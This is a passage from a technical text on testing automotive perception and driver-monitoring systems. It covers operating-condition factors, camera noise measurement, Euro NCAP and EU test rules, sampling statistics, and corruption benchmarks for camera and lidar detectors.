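Before engineers test a perception model against noise and human variation, they have to find out how much of each the model will encounter. They state the conditions under which the system should work, list what varies within those conditions, and measure how far each factor ranges and which factors occur together. They need these measurements to choose test points. If a factor is missing from the list, nobody tests for it. Uber's designers, for example, had not considered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

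### From operating conditions to a list of factors

An automated system's **operational design domain** is the set of conditions under which it should work, for example motorways in daylight at up to 95 km/h. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, specifies a hierarchy for describing these conditions under three headings: scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather, fog, dust and light) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Makers state what they include and exclude under each heading.

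Numbers make such a statement testable. Testers can tell where to measure from "rain up to 10 mm per hour", but not from "no heavy rain". Gadd's *Handling change during operation* shows lidar scans whose range shrinks as the rain increases from zero to 9 and then 17 mm per hour, so a test in "rain" means little without the rate.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, starts from hazards that arise even though no component has broken, as when a low sun blinds a working camera. Under the standard, makers identify the **triggering conditions** for these hazards, assess and reduce the risk from each, test whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new conditions after the car is on sale. The standard distinguishes known hazardous scenarios, which engineers can test one by one, from unknown ones, which makers have to search for through methods such as long drives or random combinations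 of conditions.

Neither standard supplies a finished list of what can go wrong with a particular sensor. In an article for AutoSens, Valentina Donzella reports that her research group found 16 noise factors for lidar, 30 for cameras and 23 for radars that also measure height. The group sorts them into five categories:

- differences between units of the same model
- changes over time, such as wear
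- the way people use the vehicle
- interaction with other systems
- the environment

The first two belong to $c$, the term for the sensor's settings and condition in the equation for the input. Gadd's own list for automated driving has only four entries: weather, lighting, moving objects and people, and internal settings. It is easier to work through, but a tester who reads "internal settings" wouldn't think to test five-year-old cameras.

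After listing the factors, engineers measure how often the factors occur together, because this can't be worked out from how often each occurs separately. Suppose it rains in 10% of driving hours and is dark in 20%. If rain and darkness were independent, 2% of hours would be both dark and rainy. But if it rains in 20% of the dark hours, the share is 4%, and a test plan that assumed independence would give dark, rainy conditions half the weight it should.

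### Which factors come first?

No team can test every factor thoroughly, so engineers rank them. A common method gives each factor one score for its effect and another for its likelihood, often from 1 to 10, and multiplies them. The scores are only ranks, however. An effect of 8 isn't twice as bad as an effect of 4, so the products can put factors in the wrong order. Measured frequencies and miss rates avoid this problem. With invented figures for a pedestrian detector:

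| Factor | Share of driving time | Extra misses while it lasts | Extra misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 4% | 5 points | 0.20 points |
| Film of dirt on the lens | 10% | 1 point | 0.10 points |
| Dense fog | 0.2% | 40 points | 0.08 points |

Low sun contributes most to the average and fog contributes least, but a person crossing the road is in far more danger in fog than in low sun. The maker could exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, which is hardly practical for low sun. Excluding fog only helps if the car can recognise it and stop using the system.

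Rankings of factors often rest on expert opinion. Donzella reports that specialists from industry and universities chose the environment as the factor most urgently needing attention. They reasoned that light, rain and wind can degrade several kinds of sensor, and are unpredictable and hard to reproduce or mitigate. The difficulty of reproducing a factor is a good reason to start work on it early, but doesn't measure how many crashes it causes.

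### Measuring a camera

Engineers usually measure camera noise with EMVA 1288, a standard from the European Machine Vision Association. An engineer removes the lens, lights the bare sensor evenly and takes a pair of images at each of many light levels, from darkness until the pixels are full. Subtracting one image of a pair from the other cancels the fixed pattern, which is the same in both. The random noise of both images remains, so half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of one image.

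The next step uses a property of photon noise from the physical noise model, namely that its variance equals the average number of electrons. If the camera reports $K$ brightness levels per electron and has a read noise of $r$ electrons, the variance of its output is

$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2 r^2 + K(\mu_y - \mu_{\text{dark}}),$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average output and $\mu_{\text{dark}}$ the average in darkness. (The standard also has a small term for rounding to whole levels.) Plotting the variance against the average gives a straight line with slope $K$.

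Suppose the variance is 20.25 when the output is 200 levels above darkness, and 100.25 when it is 1,000 levels above. The slope is $80/800 = 0.1$ levels per electron, so 1,000 levels correspond to 10,000 electrons. Extending the line to darkness gives a variance of 0.25, so the read noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 levels, or 5 electrons. With a calibrated light meter, the engineer can also use the same images to calculate what share of the photons the sensor converts to electrons. Averaging many frames reveals the fixed pattern, and comparing dark frames with different exposure times reveals the dark current.

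The method works best on raw output. If the camera's software halves the noise before the engineer sees the image, the variance falls to a quarter, the slope falls to 0.025, and the camera seems to collect four times as many electrons as it does. Because the lens is removed, the results exclude glare, dirt and poor focus.

One camera's results don't show how much cameras of the same model differ. In AutoSens' *Measuring Trust*, Paola Iacomussi of Italy's national metrology institute objects that simulations commonly treat sensor data as exact and don't carry the uncertainty through to the perception model. She also says that many procedures for driver-assistance sensors only check alignment, meaning whether the sensor points the right way, whereas calibration compares the sensor's readings with known reference values and states how uncertain they are. Since nobody can calibrate millions of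 sensors individually, researchers are investigating statistical methods that characterise whole production runs.

Measuring a moving sensor's variation also takes repeated drives. Gadd notes that radar scans change quickly even when the vehicle is stationary, and recommends recording the same route many times. A single pass can't separate that variation from a change in the street.

### Which drivers does a monitoring system have to handle?

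No reference lamp exists for people, so test organisations specify ranges of drivers instead. Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, calls these ranges "noise variables". Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) makes points for driver monitoring conditional on covering all of them:

| Factor | Range | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 | work |
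| Sex | male and female | work |
| Height | short woman (5th percentile) to tall man (95th percentile) | work |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick types 1 to 6 | work |
| Eye opening | 6 to 12 mm | work |
| Light | 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day) | work |
| Glasses | lenses that transmit over 70% of the light | work |
| Dark sunglasses | lenses that transmit under 15% | work or inform the driver |
| Facial hair | under 20 mm, and over 150 mm | work |
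| Face mask | protective mask over the airways | work |
| Other obstructions | hat or cap, fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up, hand at the top of the wheel | work or inform the driver |

If dark sunglasses or an obstruction in the table's last row stops the system from working, the system has ten seconds to inform the driver. Glasses are classified by how much they transmit of the light that the camera uses, so sunglasses that look black to a person may count as clear for an infrared camera. The table has gaps between its categories and doesn't cover, for example, lenses that transmit 40% of the light or a beard of 5 cm.

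The system also has to work while the driver talks. The maker only has to describe whether and how performance suffers when the driver eats, laughs, sings, smokes, rubs their eyes or sneezes.

The protocol sets no minimum number of participants. Makers submit a dossier with their own test results, and Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests figures for it that are "indicative only". For height, it suggests ten people, with one from the shortest 5%, one from the tallest 5% and eight in between. It also suggests three men and three women, two people for each pair of neighbouring skin types, and one person for each of three bands of eye opening. For each level of an obstruction, such as a short beard or a hat, it suggests 43 test cases. The suggested detection rates are 80% for most kinds of long distraction, 60% for phone use and 40% for sleep, but Euro NCAP states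 that these aren't pass marks.

A laboratory then checks a sample of the maker's claims. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears one randomly chosen accessory in each warning or intervention test: a baseball cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask. For the warning tests, Euro NCAP also randomly picks at least half of the claimed gaze locations, excluding those that are part of driving, such as the mirrors. The random choices make it harder for makers to prepare for the exact test, but the procedure sets no minimum number of drivers. It also rules out testing in rain, in visibility of 1 km or less, or while driving directly towards or away from direct sunlight, so evidence on low sun, which can overwhelm an infrared eye tracker, must come mainly from the maker.

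### The EU's distraction test

EU approval, which a new model legally needs before it can be sold, has a narrower test for distraction warnings than Euro NCAP's voluntary ratings. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) require at least one test driver, by default without glasses, hat, mask or facial hair other than eyebrows, though makers may choose to allow these features. The driver's eyes must be near the reference point used to design the cabin, and the test covers day and night unless daylight does not affect the system.

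The driver looks at up to 14 places, including each knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen. The car has to warn within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The test adds half a second to both limits to allow for measurement error. If the car misses a gaze, the tester repeats the measurement up to twice with a different action, and the car fails only if it also misses both repeats.

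Repeats protect makers from a test driver's mistakes, but they also let a system pass despite random errors. If a system misses one gaze in ten at random, it misses three in a row at a given place 0.1% of the time. Over 14 places at two speeds, it passes the whole test 97% of the time. A system that misses three gazes in ten still passes 46% of the time. The test is better at catching persistent errors, such as when the camera can't see the eyes of a driver looking at their left knee.

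The maker also has to document its tests with human drivers, including how many people took part, who they were and how the maker chose them. The European Commission (2023) requires evidence that the system works across the defined range of driver characteristics and seating positions, but the annexes don't set a minimum number of people for that evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), a proposed UN regulation builds on the EU rules. The responsible UN forum adopted the proposal in March 2026.

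For drowsiness warnings, by contrast, the EU does set a minimum. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires at least ten participants besides anyone who helped develop the system. The maker first calculates, for each person, the share of drowsy episodes that the system detected. It can then meet either of two criteria: the average over all participants exceeds 40%, or a statistical lower bound exceeds 20%, which the regulation explains as 95% of participants having a detection rate above 20%. (On the open road, the limits drop to 35% and 17.5%.)

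A system that detects 90% of episodes in five people and none in the other five would meet the first criterion, because its average is 45%, but fail the second. The Commission recommends the second criterion, since a system can meet the first while being useless to half its users, but lets the maker choose.

### More readings or more people?

How many participants a test needs depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose engineers measure a driver's reaction time $n$ times and use the average as an estimate for drivers in general. Its variance is

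$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between drivers and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation within one driver. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.4 seconds and $\sigma_w$ is 0.8 seconds, 16 readings reduce the within-driver part to $0.8/\sqrt{16} = 0.2$ seconds. The 0.4 seconds between drivers remain, and the total is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.45$ seconds. A thousand more readings of the same driver could at best bring it down to 0.4.

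With $k$ drivers, the whole expression is divided by $k$. If engineers can take 160 readings, taking 16 from each of ten drivers gives a standard error of 0.14 seconds, while taking one from each of 160 drivers gives 0.07 seconds.

Engineers need repeated readings from at least some drivers to separate the variation between drivers from the noise in their readings. The averages of drivers with 16 readings each have a variance of about $0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.20$. Engineers subtract the noise left in those averages, $0.8^2/16 = 0.04$, to get the true between-driver variance of 0.16. Without this correction, drivers appear to differ more than they do. The same calculation works for cameras, with units in place of drivers and frames in place of readings.

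For a collection of video clips, the **design effect** expresses the loss of information from repeatedly filming the same people. If each person contributes $m$ clips, and results from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

The reaction times above have a correlation of $0.16/(0.16 + 0.64) = 0.2$. With 50 drivers and 200 clips each, the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.2 = 40.8$, so the 10,000 clips carry as much information about the average as $10{,}000/40.8 \approx 245$ independent clips. More clips of the same 50 drivers could never raise this above 250. Five clips from each of 100 drivers, 500 in all, are equivalent to about 278 independent clips.

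The correlation has to come from data on the quantity being measured, because it may be high for eye opening and low for how quickly someone brakes. Clips can also share a street, a camera or the weather, and each of these creates a separate correlation.

### What a clean result allows

If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures among $n$ randomly chosen people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the **rule of three**: if a test has no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 60 people without a failure, the rate could still be about 5%, or one driver in 20. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 people without a failure.

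For small samples, the exact formula is better. If ten people are tested without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%. Euro NCAP's guidance specifies one person with an eye opening of 6 to 8 mm, and if the system works for that person, the upper limit is 95%. The test then shows that the system can work for someone with narrow eyes, but almost nothing about how often it does. These limits also assume a random sample, whereas test participants are often whoever was willing and nearby.

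The rule also works for false alarms per hour. Euro NCAP's guidance suggests 30 to 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and another 30 to 100 by night. Sixty hours without a false alarm rule out a rate above $3/60 = 0.05$ per hour, the suggested rate for distraction warnings. The suggested rate for mistaking an alert driver for an unresponsive one is 0.001 per hour. Confirming that would take 3,000 hours without a false alarm, 15 times the longest suggested total. If only a few people did all the driving, the result holds mainly for them.

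### Covering combinations

A system may cope with darkness, glasses and a face mask separately but fail when two of them coincide. Euro NCAP's guidance has three levels each for light, eyewear and facial hair, four for face coverings, and two each for hand position and make-up, which makes 432 combinations. **Pairwise coverage** requires only that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor, which takes just twelve well-chosen tests.

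A smaller case shows how it works. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Light | Glasses | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | no | no |
| 2 | day | yes | yes |
| 3 | night | no | yes |
| 4 | night | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, but the table has no test at night with both glasses and a mask. If reflections from the glasses hide the pupil and the mask hides the lower face, too little of the face may be visible for the tracker to work, and these four tests would miss the problem. Covering every combination of values for any three factors would catch it, but that takes all eight possible tests in this small example and at least 36 with Euro NCAP's factors.

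How engineers define the factors also affects which cases are tested. The guidance treats mask, hat and long hair as levels of one factor, so a driver who wears both a hat and a mask doesn't appear even among the 432 combinations. Each pair might also appear in only one test. If a pair makes the system fail half the time, a single test has an even chance of missing the failure.

Pairwise tests are for finding failures, and their average failure rate does not directly estimate the rate on the road because rare combinations count as much as common ones. To estimate that rate, engineers have to weight each combination by how often it occurs, using the joint frequencies they measured earlier. They may also want to keep some test points secret or choose them at random, since makers can tune a system to a published list. According to Auto Express, Euro NCAP has reserved the right from 2026 to vary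 its driver-assistance scenarios to find out how sensitive cars are to changes.

### Why distance doesn't predict accuracy

Engineers would avoid much of this work if they could calculate the loss of accuracy from the statistical distance between new recordings and the training data. One such measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that readings would have to move to turn one data set into the other.

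The simple pedestrian detector from earlier has a threshold of 1 and an original error rate of 2.3%. We can add a second reading, the brightness of the sky, which the detector ignores.

| What changes | Wasserstein distance | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sky brightness rises by 3 | 3 | 2.3% |
| All readings on which the detector relies rise by 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Only the readings from pedestrians rise by 1 | 0.5 | 1.1% |

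The shift with the largest distance does no harm, one with a smaller distance makes the detector nearly useless, and the one with the smallest distance improves it. The effect depends on whether the readings move across the threshold, which a distance calculated without the model can't show. A distance between inputs also can't reveal concept shift if the readings stay the same, as they could in the example of the two towns.

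Measures of image quality have a similar weakness. Donzella reports that the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares a processed image with the original pixel by pixel, correlates very poorly with how well neural networks detect vehicles. She also shows a night image that software has brightened for human viewers. The brightened image looks better, but the perception model no longer detects some of the objects in it.

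The **total variation distance** between two distributions is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between them. The distance between the joint distributions of readings and correct answers always limits how much the error rate can change, so a distance of 0.02 allows a change of at most 2 percentage points. This limit is seldom useful for images. Fixed-pattern noise can be enough to identify the camera that took an image, so two cameras of the same model may be almost the maximum distance of 1 apart, which allows nearly any change in the error rate. Estimating the distance also requires correct answers for the new data, and engineers who have those can measure the error rate directly.

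A distance is more informative once engineers calibrate it for a particular model. They test the model on several labelled data sets, plot its accuracy against the distance, and check the curve on shifts they did not use to draw it. A curve based on different kinds of weather may still predict accuracy poorly for a new camera or a new group of drivers, so engineers need labelled examples of those shifts as well.

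## What do corruption tests measure, and why do networks fail them?

Labelled examples of a shift are expensive to collect if somebody has to drive through fog and then mark every pedestrian by hand. A corruption test avoids most of that cost by adding artificial fog or noise to recordings that are already labelled. The labels stay correct because the added fog doesn't change where the pedestrians are. The drop in the model's score from the original recordings to the altered ones shows how much the corruption harms its performance.

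### From photographs to lidar scans

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created the template for later corruption tests in 2019 with ImageNet-C, an altered version of a large collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, count 75 corruptions in it, with 15 types at five severity levels each. Three types add noise, four add blur, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The rest change the contrast, warp the image, make it blocky or compress it. Classifiers are normally trained only on clean photographs, so the test measures how well they handle changes that were absent from their training.

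In 2023, Dong and others did the same for driving. They applied 27 corruptions to camera images and lidar scans from three common data sets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The corruptions cover weather, sensor noise, motion distortion, deformed objects and misaligned sensors, according to Li and colleagues' framework for testing automated driving. Dong and others corrupted only the validation data and left the training data clean, according to *RoboFusion* (2024). Scores on nuScenes-C cover ten categories of object, according to *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). On KITTI-C, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the score for cars alone, so that result does not cover pedestrians.

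Other test sets focus on particular sensors. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) was, by its own account, the first corruption benchmark for lidar object detectors. Robo3D (2023) has eight lidar corruptions at three severity levels. Its altered nuScenes scans are called nuScenes-C, the same name as a different test set. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) alters both camera and lidar data from nuScenes to test detectors that combine the two.

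### One score for many corruptions

Results come as a grid of corruptions and severity levels, which **mean corruption error** (mCE) reduces to one number. For each corruption, testers add up the model's errors over all severity levels and divide by the same sum for a reference model. They then average the ratios:

$$\text{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_l (1 - A_{i,l})}{\sum_l (1 - A^{\text{ref}}_{i,l})}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CE}_i$$

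Here $A_{i,l}$ is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1, on corruption $i$ at level $l$, and $N$ is the number of corruptions. Suppose a model's errors on noise add up to 2.4 and the reference model's to 4.0, a ratio of 0.6. On blur the sums are 1.8 and 2.0, a ratio of 0.9. The mCE is the mean of the two ratios, 75%. Dividing the combined totals, 4.2 by 6.0, would instead give 70%, because it would give more weight to noise, where both models make more errors.

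The choice of reference can reverse a comparison, so an mCE below 100% does not always mean that a model is more robust than the reference. Abou Haidar and colleagues ran Robo3D's tests with Minkowski, the lidar model that uses small cubes of space, as the reference. On the corrupted nuScenes scans, HARP-NeXt had an mCE of 105.7%, which suggests that it is less robust than Minkowski, whose mCE is 100%. But its average score over the eight corruptions was higher, at 59.9 compared with 56.4 for Minkowski.

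The reason is motion blur, where HARP-NeXt's error was 65.1% and Minkowski's was 26.6%. That ratio of 2.45 outweighs HARP-NeXt's lead on four of the other corruptions. With HARP-NeXt as the reference, Minkowski's mCE is about 122%, so each model looks worse when the other is the reference. mCE also leaves out the clean score, so it can't show how much accuracy a model lost.

### Which corruptions do the most damage?

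No single corruption is worst for every lidar model. These are some of the scores that Abou Haidar and colleagues measured, averaged over the severity levels. They use the same overlap measure as the Paris comparison, and the two data sets come from a 32-beam and a 64-beam lidar:

| Corruption | Minkowski, nuScenes | Minkowski, SemanticKITTI | FRNet, nuScenes | FRNet, SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
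| None | 73.5 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Fog | 53.6 | 55.9 | 71.2 | 50.6 |
| Wet ground | 73.9 | 54.0 | 74.1 | 59.2 |
| Snow | 40.4 | 53.3 | 66.5 | 49.5 |
| Motion blur | 73.4 | 32.9 | 39.9 | 54.9 |
| Missing beams | 68.5 | 56.3 | 67.7 | 57.3 |
| Crosstalk | 26.6 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Incomplete echoes | 63.8 | 54.4 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| Imitation of another lidar | 51.0 | 46.1 | 41.3 | 51.1 |

On nuScenes, motion blur barely lowered Minkowski's score, while crosstalk lowered it by 47 points. On SemanticKITTI, motion blur lowered it by 31 points and crosstalk by only 6. Abou Haidar and colleagues suggest that models trained on the denser SemanticKITTI scans learn to rely on fine geometry, which blur destroys. That fits Minkowski's results for blur but not for crosstalk, and blur hurt FRNet more on the sparser nuScenes scans. The simulated corruptions may also differ in strength between the two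 data sets. Either way, an engineer can't rely on results from a different lidar to identify a model's weak point.

For cameras, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, give results at each severity level. The models receive images from six cameras around a car and mark vehicles on a map seen from above. The scores are the percentage overlap between the marked and the correct areas. BEVFormer, which also uses earlier frames, scored 46.7 on clean images and much less on corrupted ones:

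| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3, with RESBev added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 29.0 | 20.5 | 15.2 | 39.2 |
| Fog | 32.0 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 38.8 |
| Frames replaced by another camera's | 30.5 | 25.8 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Overexposure | 29.3 | 25.6 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Black images from some cameras | 31.1 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 39.6 |
| Snow | 32.9 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 38.9 |
| Darkness | 32.0 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 39.7 |

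Noise and fog lowered scores the most at the highest corruption level. SimpleBEV, the best model on clean images with a score of 55.7, fell below BEVFormer on every one of these corruptions at every level. Dimming the images by 15%, which a person would hardly notice, cut SimpleBEV's score to 21.0. Other groups should repeat that measurement before anyone relies on it.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the American standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) also found that fog and a low sun were among the most harmful conditions. They tested five camera detectors on stop signs in a driving simulator and made a qualitative check with recordings from a real car. The effects were worse at greater distances, which matters because the car needs room to stop. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, their formula gives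 a stopping distance of 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. Rain can therefore weaken a detector and nearly double the distance at which it has to work, but a score averaged over all distances would not show this.

According to Kong and colleagues, the 2025 RoboSense competition included altered images in a track where vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, answered questions about driving scenes. It had no separate track for sensor corruption. In the final phase, the first-place team scored 100% in the "Corruption" category, 53.1% on multiple-choice questions about perception, and 60.4% overall. Four of the five winning teams scored at least 90% in the corruption category, but none of the five reached 61% overall.

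### Does a second sensor help?

Zhuo and colleagues compared BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, with BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar. They corrupted only the camera images. The measure here is the nuScenes detection score, which combines detection accuracy with how well the detector estimates properties such as size and orientation. Averaged over the severity levels, the scores were:

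| Corruption of the images | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (cameras and lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 70.9 |
| Overexposure | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Fog | 34.8 | 52.8 |
| Snow | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| Noise | 30.0 | 53.1 |
| Black images from some cameras | 29.8 | 52.4 |
| Darkness | 26.7 | 52.8 |

BEVFusion did about as well with corrupted images as BEVFormer did with clean ones. But it still lost about 18 points on average, nearly as many as BEVFormer's 20, even though its lidar data were untouched. The comparison doesn't include a detector that used only lidar, so it can't show whether the corrupted images still helped BEVFusion or made it worse.

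The result is a fair guide to what happens when a camera breaks, but it overstates how well the combination works in bad weather, because real fog would weaken the laser echoes at the same time as it greyed the images. A second sensor helps most when its failures have different causes from those of the first, and a test that corrupts one sensor at a time assumes that they do.

### Why networks fail

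Networks fail corruption tests partly because they can rely more on fine texture, such as the weave of a coat, than on shape, such as the coat's outline, and noise and blur both destroy texture first. Texture predicts the right answer well in clean training images, so training does little to make a network rely on shape instead. Gupta and Passerone cite earlier work that recommends testing for reliance on texture.

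Suppose neighbouring threads in a coat differ by 10 brightness levels, as do the coat and the wall behind it. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels hides both differences if a network compares single pixels. Averaging over 100 pixels on each side of the outline recovers it, as in the earlier example of a coat at night. Measuring the coat's average roughness over many pixels doesn't recover the texture, because noise is itself a fine texture and makes a smooth coat look coarse.

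A further cause lies in the network's internal arithmetic. Many image networks use **batch normalisation**, which rescales each internal signal $a$ with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ stored during training:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The next step in many networks passes on $z$ where it is positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere. If a signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, about half its values get through. If fog then lowers the contrast, so that the signal's mean falls to 1 and its standard deviation to 0.5, the network still subtracts 2. A value now has to be two standard deviations above the new mean to get through, so only about 2.3% do, and the next layer receives almost none of the information that is still in the signal.

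Recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the foggy images would let half the values through again without any retraining, but it needs a representative batch of new images. If they all showed an empty road, the new statistics would reflect the emptiness as well as the fog. Many transformer networks calculate these statistics afresh for each input, so stored values can't be the cause of failure in those layers.

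A network trained on noisy images may learn to undo one type of noise in a way that doesn't work for others. This may explain why, in Geirhos's experiments, training on salt-and-pepper noise gave no protection against uniform noise. Black and white specks are easy to remove by ignoring every pixel that is exactly 0 or 255, but this doesn't help against uniform noise, which leaves few pixels at those values. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces uniform noise but smears the specks. For example, averaging one white pixel of 255 with four pixels of 100 gives 131.

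These mechanisms are hard to tell apart from a benchmark score because fog, for example, changes both the image's texture and the network's internal statistics. An engineer who suspects that the stored statistics are the cause can replace only those and measure how much accuracy recovers.

### What training on corrupted data has changed

Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, added a corrupted copy of each clean lidar scan to the training data. They used six corruptions: fewer points, extra points, shifted points, background clutter, rain and snow, all at level 4 of 5. The table gives average precision for cars before and after retraining on the mixture of clean and corrupted scans. The researchers report results by distance for ONCE, a second driving data set.

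| Detector and data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, KITTI | 80.7 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| SECOND, KITTI | 81.6 | 78.0 | 62.2 | 67.8 |
| PointRCNN, ONCE, under 30 m | 73.8 | 73.2 | 49.6 | 64.6 |
| PointRCNN, ONCE, over 50 m | 17.7 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| SECOND, ONCE, under 30 m | 85.2 | 85.0 | 55.3 | 72.3 |
| SECOND, ONCE, over 50 m | 54.0 | 55.4 | 21.2 | 25.6 |

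On KITTI, retraining recovered between a fifth and a third of the score lost to the corruptions. On nearby cars in ONCE it recovered more than half, but on distant ones PointRCNN gained almost nothing. A distant car has few points, and training cannot restore those that the corruption removed. The scores before retraining on KITTI and ONCE come from released detectors trained by others, so part of the difference may be due to the training procedure rather than the corrupted data.

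The order of training also mattered. On KITTI cars, Han and colleagues raised PointRCNN's score on corrupted scans from 64.9 to 67.1 by training it first on scans where corruption hardly changed the predictions of seven other detectors. Its score on clean scans also rose, from 79.6 to 82.1.

Pedestrian detection benefited less. The full method, which combines this ordering with a smaller network, raised SECOND's pedestrian score on corrupted KITTI scans from 36.9 to 37.7 but lowered it on clean scans from 51.2 to 45.0. The smaller network may account for some of that loss. Still, if clear weather is much more common than weather like level 4, this detector would be worse at detecting pedestrians on most days.

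Han and colleagues trained and tested on the same six corruptions, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to other corruptions. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with RESBev, an add-on that predicts the current map from the previous frame and the car's movement, then corrects the prediction with the current images. They trained it on fog, overexposure, replaced frames and two kinds of deliberate attack. As the earlier table shows, it helped BEVFormer just as much with snow, darkness, noise and black images, which were not in its training.

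Newer models are not necessarily more robust. On the corrupted SemanticKITTI scans, KPConv, which dates from 2019, had the same mCE as the more recent FRNet, 99.5%, even though FRNet scored higher on clean scans. None of the models that Abou Haidar and colleagues timed on this data set kept up with the lidar, which produced ten scans per second. KPConv processed one scan every two seconds on a computer of the kind used in vehicles.

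### How bad is severity level 3?

A severity level is usually a design choice rather than a measurement. Zhuo and colleagues chose their levels to avoid "excessive performance drops", and Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Both choices depended partly on how the corruption affected models. This is sensible for comparing models, because scores that are all high or all near zero would barely separate them. But the size of the drop then partly reflects the designers' choice, so a manufacturer can't use it to predict how a car will perform in the rain.

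The steps between levels can also be uneven. For darkness, Zhuo and colleagues multiplied the brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so levels 2 and 3 are nearly the same. Yet SimpleBEV lost about 4.7 points from level 1 to level 2 and again from level 2 to level 3. The second change in brightness is much smaller and shouldn't matter as much, which is another reason to repeat these tests.

Their fog has density settings of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5, with no unit. Visibility, the distance at which a dark object's contrast falls to about 5%, is roughly $3/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the extinction coefficient from the Beer–Lambert law. If the settings were values of $\alpha$ per metre, even the mildest fog would limit visibility to 10 m, so they must be on some other scale. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes the DENSE data set, which includes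 real fog with visibilities between 20 and 100 m. A pedestrian 30 m away keeps about 41% of their contrast when visibility is 100 m, and about 1% when it is 20 m. If a benchmark gave its fog levels in metres of visibility, engineers could compare them with weather records and with the operational design domain.

The noise that Zhuo and colleagues add is unrealistic in both strength and form. They add Gaussian noise to the finished image with a standard deviation of 10% to 30% of its brightness range. If the range is 0 to 255, the mildest noise has a standard deviation of about 25, ten times that of the deepest shadows in the earlier tone-mapping example. The noise is also even across the image and uncorrelated between pixels, which makes it a poor imitation of the noise in real finished images. A network's result on this test may therefore not predict how well it handles a real night image,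 where denoising and compression have smeared the remaining noise.

Scoring frames separately also hides whether a corruption persists from one frame to the next. If a corruption is random in each frame, a model that uses several frames can often recover what it lost in one of them, but dirt on a lens blocks the same area every time. This matters for RESBev, whose score barely fell even when four of six cameras delivered black images. Zhuo and colleagues corrupted up to 50 frames in a row and found little further loss. They say they chose the failed cameras at random, but not whether the same cameras stayed dark throughout. If they chose new cameras for each frame, the previous frame would often show a car missing from the current one, which would not happen with a camera that stayed broken.

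### Do synthetic corruptions predict real weather?

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this directly. They took models that assign every pixel in a street scene to a class, all trained on Cityscapes, a data set of German and neighbouring cities. They scored the models on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3, and on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Then they calculated how closely the two sets of scores rose and fell together across models:

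| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

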